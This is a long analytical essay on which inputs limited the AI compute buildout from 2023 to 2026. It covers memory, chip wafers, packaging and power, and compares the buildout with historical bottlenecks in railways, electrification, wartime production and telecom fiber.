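4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

DRAM prices rose 350% in a year, while output rose 4%. If memory makers were at least covering their costs a year earlier, and those costs have not risen, DRAM now sells for at least 4.5 times what it costs to make. The increases also imply a one-year supply elasticity of about 0.01. This somewhat understates how much makers responded to higher prices, because they moved wafers into HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer.

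By June the shortage had spread from HBM and premium DRAM to virtually every kind of memory (Han, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*, 2026). HBM was relatively cheap for a while because buyers had fixed its price in earlier contracts. The HBM in a B200 costs $2,900, or about $1.90 per gigabit. The market researcher TrendForce expects the newer HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, though some of that increase pays for higher speed (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

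TrendForce also expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then by less each quarter until increases reach 0–5% in late 2027. Compounded, its quarterly forecasts imply that prices would still be between 8% and 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the start.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) probably overstates how much large cloud companies will spend on memory. Its widely quoted estimate is that memory will take 47% of their capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending rises another 50%. This implies that they will spend about 9% less in 2027 on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, which is hard to believe during a buildout. On Bernstein's figures, memory and storage make up only about 16% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI site, although cloud companies also buy many ordinary servers.

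### Wafers, turbines, land and grid capacity

TSMC has hardly raised its prices. A 3-nanometer wafer costs roughly $18,400, about 8% more than one from the previous generation. In March, Patel said TSMC was not raising prices even as memory makers were on course to double or triple theirs again. TSMC's gross margin was about 60% in 2025, so its prices averaged about 2.5 times production cost across the whole company.

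Turbine makers negotiate prices privately, and the shortage shows up mainly as a wait of several years. The price of avoiding that wait is easier to see. Fuel cells, which are quick to install, cost developers about twice as much per kilowatt as engines and small turbines.

Powered land, a site with the right to draw electricity, rarely has a public price either, because sellers usually bundle it with a building or GPUs. Its value can be roughly inferred from one contract. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the data center company IREN will charge Microsoft about $48.3 million per megawatt over five years for a site with GPUs installed. Building and equipping the site costs IREN $43–45 million per megawatt before electricity, staff and interest, so IREN collects almost nothing extra for having a site with power.

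PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, holds capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in a future year. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting June 2024, and rose to $333.44 for the year starting June 2027, in an auction held in December 2025. At that price, a new engine plant costing $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt would earn back 6–8% of its cost each year from capacity payments alone.

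| Input | Price | Change | Markup over cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 rental | $2.74 an hour, October 2026 | Above the $2.40 top leases of March | 2.0 times cost |
| B200 rental | $6.62–8.92 an hour, December 2026 | Up 20–40% in three months | 3.6–4.8 times cost |
| DRAM of all kinds | Varies by product | Up about 4.5-fold in a year | Probably at least 4.5 times cost |
| HBM | $3–5.50 per gigabit, forecast for 2027 | Up from about $1.90 in a B200 | No reliable figure |
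| TSMC 3-nanometer wafer | About $18,400 | Little changed as of March 2026 | About 2.5 times cost, company-wide |
| Gas turbines | Private contracts | Waits of 4–7 years | Buyers pay about double for faster equipment |
| Powered land | Usually bundled | No reliable figure | Almost none in IREN's Microsoft deal |
| PJM capacity | $333 per megawatt-day, December 2025 | Up 11.5-fold over three auctions | Unclear, since PJM capped the price |

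### Scarce inputs that look cheap

TSMC decides which customers get its wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder. Chiam and colleagues say it is giving AI customers clear priority over makers of phones and PCs. Customers without priority wait or redesign their chips for another process. In early 2026, the same researchers asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest GPU cluster and found that all the capacity was already taken.

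When a supplier keeps its price low, the profit from scarcity goes to whoever gets the allocation. TSMC earns about $2,000 for the dies and packaging in a B200, or about 5 cents an hour over five years of continuous use. On the same basis, Nvidia's markup is about 58 cents an hour, and renters now pay at least $6.62 an hour. Patel's interviewer pointed to the same imbalance. TSMC invested about $100 billion over three years, only part of it for Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia was earning at a rate of about $160 billion a year.

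ASML's prices are lower still in relation to what depends on them. The 3.5 EUV tools behind each $50 billion gigawatt cost roughly $340 million apiece, or $1.2 billion. That 40-fold gap is not the tools' shadow price, because most of the $50 billion pays for other things. A better estimate starts with what the data center earns beyond its costs. A gigawatt rented for $10–13 billion a year in March, while depreciation and electricity come to about $7.9 billion on Bernstein's figures:

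$10–13 billion − $7.9 billion ≈ $2.1–5.1 billion a year

× 6 years ≈ $13–31 billion per gigawatt

÷ 3.5 tools ≈ $3.6–8.7 billion per tool

If EUV tools were the only constraint on supply, the chips from a single year would make one more tool worth 10 to 25 times its price, and a tool can work for ten years. The result is sensitive to construction costs. Using Patel's $50 billion figure for a data center instead of Bernstein's $39.5 billion lowers the bottom of the range to about $0.6 billion, still nearly twice the tool's price. The calculation leaves out interest, staff, and the fall in rents that more chips would cause. It also describes a future shortage, because without spare cleanrooms the shadow price of another tool in 2026 is often close to zero.

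Long contracts can also hide scarcity. Cape Fear Advisors collected rents from company disclosures and found that they fall steeply as the buyer's commitment gets longer. A megawatt costs about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months, more than $20 million on three-year contracts and $9.7–18.7 million on five-year ones. Construction and equipment, spread over five years, cost $8.6–11.4 million a year. The cheapest five-year rents fall within that range, so someone who saw only those contracts would conclude that compute was plentiful.

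The companies signed these contracts at different times and for different chips, and they don't all measure a megawatt the same way, so contract length explains only part of the spread. Expectations may explain some of the rest. If the first year of the most expensive five-year contract is worth the full $40 million, the other four years would average about $13 million, only a little above cost. That would suggest that both sides expect the shortage to ease. But over the past year GPU rents rose faster than the market had predicted, according to a researcher at the price-index company Silicon Data quoted by Internetua.

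Memory contracts have the same effect. Long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Forecasts of 10–15% price increases for the quarter therefore understate the increase for a buyer without such an agreement.

A price cap held PJM's capacity auction to $333.44 per megawatt-day, and PJM still came up about 6.6 GW short of its reliability target. PJM estimates that the price would have been about $530 without the cap. Even that would hardly deter an AI developer, because capacity for a gigawatt costs about $122 million a year at the capped price, or roughly 1% of what a gigawatt of AI compute rents for. A capacity price high enough to make data centers cut back would ruin many other customers first.

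### Plentiful inputs that look expensive

A high markup can also come from market power. A company with no close competitor maximizes profit when its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. Nvidia's gross margin of about 80% would therefore maximize its profit even without a shortage if a 1% price rise reduced its unit sales by 1.25%. We can distinguish market power from a shortage by checking whether the company can fill another order at today's price. A monopolist with spare capacity could fill it, while a company facing a shortage would have to put the buyer on a waiting list.

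Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM, so market power could explain some of the rise in memory prices, but probably not most of it. The same companies had no such power in 2023, when they lost money, and they are now adding capacity, which they would have little reason to do if they were holding back output to keep prices high.

Buyers who expect a shortage can make it look worse by ordering more than they need, or by placing the same order with two suppliers and planning to cancel one. PC makers are still buying memory eagerly, even though high prices are hurting their sales, because they expect tight supply in 2027 (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). Something similar may have happened with GPUs. Brokers suggest that some AI startups committed to more servers than they need and are now quietly renting out the excess, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are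 Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. While the startups held that excess, it would have raised prices for other buyers without reducing the world's total compute.

### What prices favor in late 2026

Prices are fairly strong evidence that memory is the scarcest input. No other input has had such a large price rise with so little extra output, and because of the price ceilings, the shortage is probably worse than average prices indicate. Stockpiling may explain some of the 4.5-fold increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

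TSMC would charge much the same for its wafers even if they were as scarce as memory, so the case that they are scarce has to rest on waiting lists and full production lines.

Prices are even less useful for telling whether chips or power is the scarcer input. A GPU's rent covers the chip, the building and the electricity together, so a high rent shows that working compute is scarce but not which part of it. Comparing the rent of a running GPU with the resale price of an uninstalled one would be more useful. If power were the binding constraint, uninstalled GPUs would sell at a discount while running ones stayed expensive. The late-November reports of unsold servers, when rent indexes were still high, fit that pattern, but they fit a fall in demand just as well if the indexes lag.

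## How the scarce input changed from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, packaging and memory limited the supply of accelerators. During 2025, some of the largest buyers began to complain they had nowhere to plug in their chips, and by March 2026 SemiAnalysis was blaming a shortage of N3 wafers and memory. These periods overlap, and the people reporting these shortages were not always describing the same thing.

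### Packaging, then memory

At the end of 2023, TSMC could process only 13,000–16,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, the packaging that joins processors to HBM. Capacity rose to 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years. TSMC doesn't publish these figures, so Epoch AI relies on estimates from SemiWiki and TrendForce.

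Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. These estimates start in 2024, so the evidence for 2023 is less direct. But four customers could fill the lines even after capacity had grown about 2.6-fold in a year, so packaging was probably scarce before that growth too. Chiam and colleagues also name packaging as one of the constraints in the years after ChatGPT's launch.

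More packaging let designers use more memory, and each new chip also needed more. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. If every buyer had switched from the H200 to the B300, twice as much HBM would have supplied about the same number of chips. The HBM market roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 by Micron's estimates, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were taking nearly all of the supply. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

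Epoch AI partly attributes the four designers' growing share of HBM to the loss of Chinese buyers. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to China in December 2024 alone, close to the whole industry's average monthly sales that year. New US export controls then closed off the market. This should have left more HBM for everyone else, but it still became scarcer, which shows how fast American demand was growing.

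TSMC relieved the packaging shortage in about two years because packaging lines are quicker to build than chip plants. Memory makers need new plants, and after their losses in 2023 they were slow to start any. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV tools for them.

### AI's share of each input

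In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic (wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometer processes). Epoch AI estimated how many chips each company made and how much logic, packaging and memory those chips would have needed. It then compared each total with supply at the time that input was needed, about 16 weeks before shipment for logic and at least eight weeks before for packaging and memory.

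If the designers already use 90% of an input's supply, they can gain little by outbidding other customers. With a share s, taking all the rest would increase their supply by (1 − s)/s, or about 11% when s is 90%. But a high share is not evidence that the input is scarce. Hardly anyone except AI companies buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so the share would be high even in a glut.

| Input | Period | Share used for AI | Gain from taking the rest |
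|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging and HBM | 2025 | Over 90% | Under 11% |
| Logic, 3 to 5 nanometers | 2025 | About 12% | About 730% |
| N3 logic only | 2026, projected | Just under 60% | About 70% |
| N3 logic only | 2027, projected | 86% | 16% |

The first two rows cover the four designers' accelerators, and the N3 projections come from Chiam and colleagues.

In 2025 TSMC's advanced lines were busy, but an AI chip designer short of logic wafers could still get more by outbidding any of many other customers, such as phone makers. By 2027 almost no such customers will be left to outbid on N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

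The jump from 12% to nearly 60% makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the projections count only N3 wafers and include processors and networking chips for AI servers. Phones will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. They can account for at most the roughly 40% that AI does not use, which implies that AI will use more than 600,000. That is nearly a fifth of the 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers that Epoch AI counted for 2025, and it excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which still use an older process and will outsell Rubin in 2026. AI's share of all advanced logic is therefore rising quickly but is still well below 60%.

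### Chips without buildings

Around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman whether there might be a surplus of compute within two or three years. Nadella answered that the bigger problem was power and building sites fast enough close to it. TechRadar quotes him as saying that chips were not the problem: "I don't have warm shells to plug into."

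Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that a shell is an empty data center building that already has power and other infrastructure. Nadella was complaining about a shortage of finished buildings with electricity, which a country can have even when its power plants have spare capacity.

Nadella's remarks point to a real shortage of buildings, but he gave no number of idle chips, and there may not have been many. News reports nevertheless described a stockpile. Dantonio (2025), in *Microsoft Struggles with Power Constraints for New AI Hardware*, wrote that Microsoft had more GPUs than it could power. In Techzine's fuller quotation, Nadella says that a company unable to build fast enough "may actually have" chips it can't plug in. He went on to call the missing building shells his problem "today".

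Epoch AI's finding that memory and packaging limited chip production in 2025 is compatible with this. Microsoft had already received its chips, so the shadow price of another chip was close to zero for Microsoft, while a company with an empty powered building would have valued the same chip highly. Microsoft could also rent space from such a company, as it later did from IREN.

### The shortage reaches N3

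On March 12, 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry had moved on from shortages of packaging and power and was now "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". They argued that the large cloud companies would have spent even more if they could have bought the chips.

TSMC's N3 capacity ran short because nearly every chip designer moved to N3 at about the same time. Google's TPU v7 was already in production on N3 in 2025, Amazon's Trainium3 followed in early 2026, and Nvidia was switching from Blackwell to Rubin. TSMC had not prepared for this and had no cleanroom space to add many more tools. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

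They described packaging as tight but easing. TSMC's expansion and other suppliers had helped. Nvidia sent H200s bound for China to Amkor for packaging, and Google and Amazon were adopting Intel's alternative to CoWoS. But TSMC was also planning its packaging lines around the number of N3 wafers it could make, since extra lines would have had nothing to package. The wafer shortage therefore caused part of the easing, and packaging could tighten again when the new wafer plants open.

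It is less clear how far the shortage of powered buildings had eased. Developers had found ways to build faster, many by using on-site generators. Patel expected about 20 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2026, and said that Meta alone was adding as much capacity that year as its entire fleet had in 2022. Yet in the same interview he said that late data centers were causing some cloud companies to miss delivery targets, and he named Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among those with delays. SemiAnalysis still listed data centers and power among the major constraints. Chips had probably become scarcer relative to buildings, but buildings were still not easy to get.

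### Who still blamed power in 2026

Ardestani and colleagues, the Meta engineers who planned a 150 MW cluster, wrote in May 2026 that electricity had overtaken accelerators as the main limit on AI. Much of their evidence is older. Their power measurements come from 2025, and the main decisions probably date from 2024, because Meta plans a site's power 6–12 months before a new accelerator goes on sale. They were also filling buildings with a fixed power supply. An owner in that position will find power scarce whenever it can get enough chips to fill the site, even during a global chip shortage.

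Their evidence about the country as a whole is weaker. They point out that US generating capacity grew by only 41 GW in 2024, while OpenAI had announced plans for tens of gigawatts. But OpenAI's plans cover several years, and 41 GW is about twice what Patel expected American data centers to add in 2026. The margin is still smaller than these figures suggest, because other customers need new power too and a gigawatt of solar panels does not supply a gigawatt around the clock.

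Yu (2026) took a similar view in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, published in June by *DIGITIMES*, a Taiwanese technology publication. Yu was less concerned about whether enough electricity existed than about whether it would arrive on time and be carbon-free at every hour. The second condition matters because a company that insists on carbon-free power around the clock may run short when a competitor willing to burn gas does not.

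Reports of delayed construction are harder to explain away because they cover the same country and months as SemiAnalysis's claim. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 might be late or canceled. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites June reports that builders had started work on only half of the sites due to open that year. Few of the others can have opened on time, because even a fast project usually takes about a year.

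But falling short of plans does not necessarily mean having too few data centers for the available chips. Developers announce many projects that they never build. TechInsights counts more than 200 GW announced worldwide and expects developers to build only a little over 100 GW in the next five years. If developers had planned twice as many buildings as chipmakers could fill, failing to build half of them would leave no chips idle.

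Differences in date, company and region therefore explain much but not all of the disagreement. Nadella and the Meta engineers described what held back their own companies, mainly in 2025. SemiAnalysis described what limited total deployment in 2026. Some American cloud companies were clearly still short of finished buildings in 2026, while others lacked the chips to fill more space.

### The third quarter of 2026

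TSMC described its capacity shortage in stronger terms as the year went on. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that supply was "a little bit tight" and that TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). On October 15 he told investors that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. The story also reports that TSMC had raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

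An analyst on the October call asked whether customers would have the power and money to use all these chips. TSMC had sent teams to the United States to check. Wei said that their findings on construction and electricity were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared, according to a transcript in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn (*台积电法说会*, 2026). 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC still expected demand to exceed supply after allowing for power and its customers' finances.

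This is the best direct evidence that chips were scarcer than power in late 2026, but it comes from TSMC, which had a strong reason to calm investors because chip stocks were falling that day on doubts about AI spending. But TSMC will be left with half-empty plants if its customers cannot install the chips they order, so it also had good reason to check carefully that they could.

박 reports that TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. But according to Yicai, Wei said that customers kept raising their requests and that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

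Phone makers had not yet suffered much at TSMC, where smartphone revenue rose 10% from the previous quarter. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 22% and reached 68% of the total. Some phone chips are moving to the newer 2-nanometer process, which leaves more N3 capacity for AI.

TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned capacity, but it is still expanding N3. It is now converting 5-nanometer tools to N3. New N3 plants should start production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona that summer or fall, followed by another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. The tools for these plants are also in short supply. The analyst who asked about power also mentioned a shortage of lasers for networking equipment, which had hardly been part of the earlier shortages.

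Memory buyers could expect no quick relief either. In May Epoch AI reported that the HBM shortage was likely to last through 2027.

Microsoft's results for the same quarter are consistent with a shortage of either chips or buildings. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion, while capital spending was $45.2 billion, below a forecast of more than $50 billion. With sales growing that fast, Microsoft probably still had uses for new capacity. Late chip deliveries or late construction could have pushed spending into the next quarter. Cheaper equipment could also explain the lower spending, but that is unlikely given how much memory cost.

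By October, TSMC had pledged $265 billion for Arizona. In early December it committed another $100 billion to the United States (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). Epoch AI estimates that a new chip plant takes four to five years to go from commitment to full production, so any plant started from scratch with this money will come too late to ease the N3 shortage of 2026 and 2027.

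## Bottlenecks in earlier infrastructure booms

Like the AI buildout since 2023, earlier infrastructure booms went from one shortage to the next. In the four cases below, physical shortages often slowed growth, but a lack of money or demand ended it.

| Boom | First scarce input | What relieved it | What became scarce next | What ended the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Probably parliamentary approval | More specialists, hundreds of approvals | Investors' cash | Money and weak demand |
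| Electrification, to about 1940 | Power more than a mile from a generator | Alternating current | Suitable motors, then converted factories | Few factories left to convert |
| US war production, 1940–44 | Machine tools and factories | New and converted plants | Metals, then components, then workers | Cuts in military orders |
| Telecom fiber, 1996–2002 | Probably undersea cable, ships and permits | New competitors | Paying traffic | Weak demand |

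### British railways

A company needed an act of Parliament to build a railway, so approval was probably the first bottleneck. The number of parliamentary agents, who steered railway bills through Parliament, rose from 27 in 1841 to 141 in 1851, according to the history blog richardjohnbr (2008). Parliament approved more than 400 new railway projects between 1844 and 1846, and some investors bought into companies that had not surveyed a route (Third Bit, *A Short History of Fads*, 2026).

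Cash ran short next because investors had bought their shares in installments. Someone who had put £10 toward a £100 share still owed £90. Many could not make the later payments, and promoters abandoned many of the schemes, according to the research website Railway Mania. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that the boom cost as much, relative to the size of the economy, as $4–5 trillion would have in the United States when he wrote. Almost all of the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Activity peaked in 1847.

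Demand was also too low to support so many lines. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have foreseen this from reliable figures available at the time. Lack of money and lack of demand are hard to separate as causes, because investors are less willing to pay the next installment on their railway shares when traffic is disappointing.

Historians disagree about why established railways overbuilt. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, argue that these companies were defending their positions, and might have done worse if they had not expanded while their rivals did. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways began the expansion themselves. If Campbell and Turner are right, an industry can build far too much even when each company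 acts sensibly.

### Electrification and reverse salients

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called the lagging part of a technological system a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of a front that has fallen behind the rest. The lagging part holds back the whole system, so inventors concentrate on it.

Edison's direct-current network lost voltage when it sent power more than a mile, according to GE. To serve a wider area, he would have needed more generating stations or much thicker wire. Campbell's *Reverse Salients* quotes the writer Tom Standage, who says this weakness led other inventors to develop alternating current. Transformers can easily raise the voltage of alternating current. At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much to resistance.

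This created a new problem, because the electric motors of the time ran only on direct current, as The Roots of Progress explains. Even after suitable motors appeared around 1890, factories took about fifty years to replace their old systems of shafts and belts. For much of that time, the pace depended on customers' willingness to rebuild. Growth from these conversions ended when few unconverted factories were left, which is a limit on demand rather than supply.

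A reverse salient differs slightly from a binding constraint because it can be a component that doesn't work well enough, no matter how many a company can buy. According to Rough Type, reverse salients can also recur in the same place after engineers thought they had solved the problem, and this could happen with chip packaging.

### US war production

US munitions output, measured at 1943 costs, rose from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $61.3 billion in 1944. Machine tools were an early bottleneck. Time's *Bottlenecks* reports that specialized tools took up to two years to build and that most toolbuilders were small family firms with little capital to expand. According to American Machinist, officials knew that the country needed new plants but often did not realize that the buildings would be useless without machine tools. Machine tool output peaked in 1942.

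New factories then needed more metal than the mills could supply. Shipyards, for example, expanded much faster than the steel industry, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*. The government tried to direct materials to the most important contracts by giving each one a priority rating. But officials gave so many contracts the top rating, A-1, that it meant little, and they had to create higher ones.

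In November 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw the war economy, announced the Controlled Materials Plan to replace this system. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. It worked as follows:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of each metal it needed.
2. The Board compared these requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
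3. The agency cut its program to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. Contractors passed allotment numbers, which worked like ration tickets, to their subcontractors.
5. Mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the Board.

The number of claimant agencies grew from seven to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), which describes the allotments as quarterly. Companies that made general-purpose parts for many customers applied directly to the Board. Anyone who cheated could be fined $10,000, imprisoned for a year, or both.

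Officials expected that rationing three metals would restrain demand for everything else. An agency that received steel for fewer ships would also order fewer engines and need fewer welders.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the Board expected a supply of only 15.4 million. It allotted them 16.7 million, and they distributed 15.9 million to their contractors. For aluminum, they distributed only 88% of the expected supply. Agencies had exaggerated their needs, and some had cut their programs after receiving their allotments. If metal had still been severely short, they would probably have distributed every ton.

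Many historians have credited the plan with the jump in munitions output from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, show that this conclusion depends on annual figures. The plan became mandatory only in July 1943, when monthly output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They also tested whether output grew faster after the plan began, allowing for how many unemployed workers could still be hired. The estimated effect was positive for most kinds of munitions but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The plan may have reduced waste, but it came too late to explain most of the growth.

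Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush. The government paid well and took on much of the risk, and companies rushed to build. The aluminum maker Alcoa, for example, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943. New factories took time to finish, so output would have surged in 1942 and 1943 even without central planning.

By 1944 the United States had enough factories and metal, and even the supply of components was under control. Only labor was still tight, mainly because particular skills were scarce in particular places, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945).

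War production stopped growing because the military needed less. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel the following March. Each then fell because orders fell, while the mills had spare capacity. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* dates the overall peak in war production to November 1943. When fighting in Europe proved harder than expected in late 1944, the military raised its orders again. By then some factories had lost workers they could not quickly replace, so the earlier cuts had created a labor bottleneck.

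### Telecom fiber

Global Crossing, which built undersea cables in the late 1990s, seems to have expected that a shortage of fiber, cable-laying ships and permits would keep competitors out. According to Odlyzko, many competitors entered anyway. Global Crossing assumed that traffic would grow 100% a year, while much of the industry talked of 1,000%. Over three years, traffic would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 1,300-fold at the second, so a network built for the second would have been almost entirely empty if the first was right.

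American companies wasted roughly $100 billion on long-distance fiber. Odlyzko (2005), in *Technobubbles*, blames the collapse of both the fiber and railway booms on huge overestimates of demand, which people could have recognized as foolish at the time.

Much of the fiber laid during the 1990s telecom bubble was probably never used, because better fiber came on the market. Companies later ran newer fiber through some of the empty conduits, the pipes that hold the cables. Odlyzko (2023) bases this account in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* on conversations with people in the industry, and says he would like to see real data.

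### How a shortage directs invention

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asks why companies try to solve one technical problem rather than another. A company can profit from reducing any cost, so the profit motive alone does not explain its choice. Rosenberg argues that engineers usually work on whichever constraint restricts them most. Often this constraint arises because one part of a machine or process has improved and the parts around it cannot keep up.

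In 1900, Frederick Taylor and his colleagues exhibited tools made of a new steel that could cut hard metal at 80–100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of about 18–22 feet for heavy cuts. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned them with heavier frames and stronger drives. They also replaced a primitive system of pulleys with gears that let the operator change speed by moving a lever, which the new cutting tools did not strictly require. Solving one bottleneck can therefore leave an industry with better equipment than it needed for that purpose.

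Legal limits can also lead to new inventions. When engineers planned a railway bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales in the 1840s, the British Admiralty required them to leave enough room for ships. To do so, the engineers invented a new type of bridge and learned a great deal about the strength of iron, which helped people design cranes, ships and buildings.

Rosenberg admits that such examples prove nothing by themselves, since it's easy to pick cases where a shortage led to an invention. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) tests the idea better, using records from American aircraft plants in the Second World War. The military's changing strategy raised demand for some types of aircraft more than others, which lets Ilzetzki separate the effect of demand from other differences between plants. Productivity rose mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved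 their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism.

If AI companies respond in the same way, forecasts that extrapolate from a current shortage will tend to overestimate how long it will last. Meta's engineers, for example, found ways to get more computing from a fixed power supply. But the aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied were making better use of existing inputs, which is easier than inventing a substitute for high-bandwidth memory or an EUV tool.

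### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies are also borrowing money and buying long-lived assets, such as buildings and power plants, before they know how much demand there will be. Some of their orders are speculative. Developers announce many data centers they never build, much as railway promoters planned lines they never finished. PC makers are stockpiling memory, and wartime agencies likewise asked for more steel than they needed.

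However, chips lose value much faster than railway track unless new chips are scarce. An AI company that bought too many would therefore have much less time to wait for demand to grow than a railway that opened too early.

The contrast with fiber is weaker, because much of the fiber from around 2000 was outdated before anyone used it. The conduits lasted, and the buildings and power equipment at an AI site could also outlast several generations of chips. The buildings and power equipment account for about a third of the cost of a one-gigawatt site, according to Bernstein's figures.

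Competition is also less likely to relieve some of AI's shortages. During the war, outsiders such as the builder Henry Kaiser entered shipbuilding and other industries, and the number of plants making aircraft engines and propellers rose from 41 to 81. New suppliers have similarly entered the market for on-site power for data centers. But ASML has no competitor in EUV tools, and none is likely to appear in time to matter this decade.

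The war economy also had more room to expand at the start than the AI industry has now. In 1940, 8.1 million Americans were unemployed, while the makers of HBM and advanced chips are already running close to full capacity. The government also guaranteed much of the demand for weapons, whereas AI companies have to find paying customers.

### How much four cases can prove

The four cases show that a boom can end while physical inputs are still available, but they say little about how often this happens. Suppose that 30% of all infrastructure booms end because some physical input runs out. In four booms chosen at random, the chance of seeing no such ending is

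0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

So even a random sample of four booms would miss these endings about a quarter of the time. These four are not a random sample, because historians write most about booms that were unusually large or ended badly. They also aren't fully independent evidence, since the judgments about demand for railways and fiber both come largely from Odlyzko.

A different choice of cases could also change the answer. Odlyzko counts three great railway manias in Britain, and the one in the 1830s turned out much better than the next one. Share prices collapsed, but investors kept paying for construction, prices recovered, and shareholders eventually earned above-market returns.

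## Whether power or chips will bind first

Most forecasters who expect a physical shortage to slow AI name either electricity or chips. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing. Patel thinks chips will be scarce for longer, because the supply chain for power is much simpler. The two claims cover different places, since a chip shortage affects every country and the power shortage is mostly an American problem. When the analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs, people there treated electricity as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025).

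### The case for power

American electricity use has hardly grown since 2007, so utilities had little reason to expand. Since 2010 the country's power plants have gained 172 GW of rated capacity, for a total of 1,318 GW. But CSIS estimates that the amount available at peak demand has not risen and may have fallen, because wind and solar have replaced coal. PJM, the largest US grid, counts 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity toward meeting peak demand, 78% of a gas plant's and only 13% of a solar farm's. Replacing 1 GW of coal therefore takes

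0.84 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 6.5 GW of solar.

CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. It admits that applying PJM's percentages to the whole country is rough.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it. Before a grid operator connects a new site or power plant, it simulates the grid at peak demand to identify the upgrades the project needs. Operators take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing, so developers file many speculative ones. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects further back in the queue. The median wait to connect a new power plant rose from under 20 months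 in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centers in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The shortage of generation occurs at peak hours, since 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid sat unused for half of 2024. The queue causes part of that shortage, because it holds up power plants as well as data centers. Works in Progress estimates that connecting 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue would have cut the cost of its 2025 capacity auction by 63%. But better delivery would not eliminate the shortage, because the Texas grid operator expects to run short in the summer of 2028.

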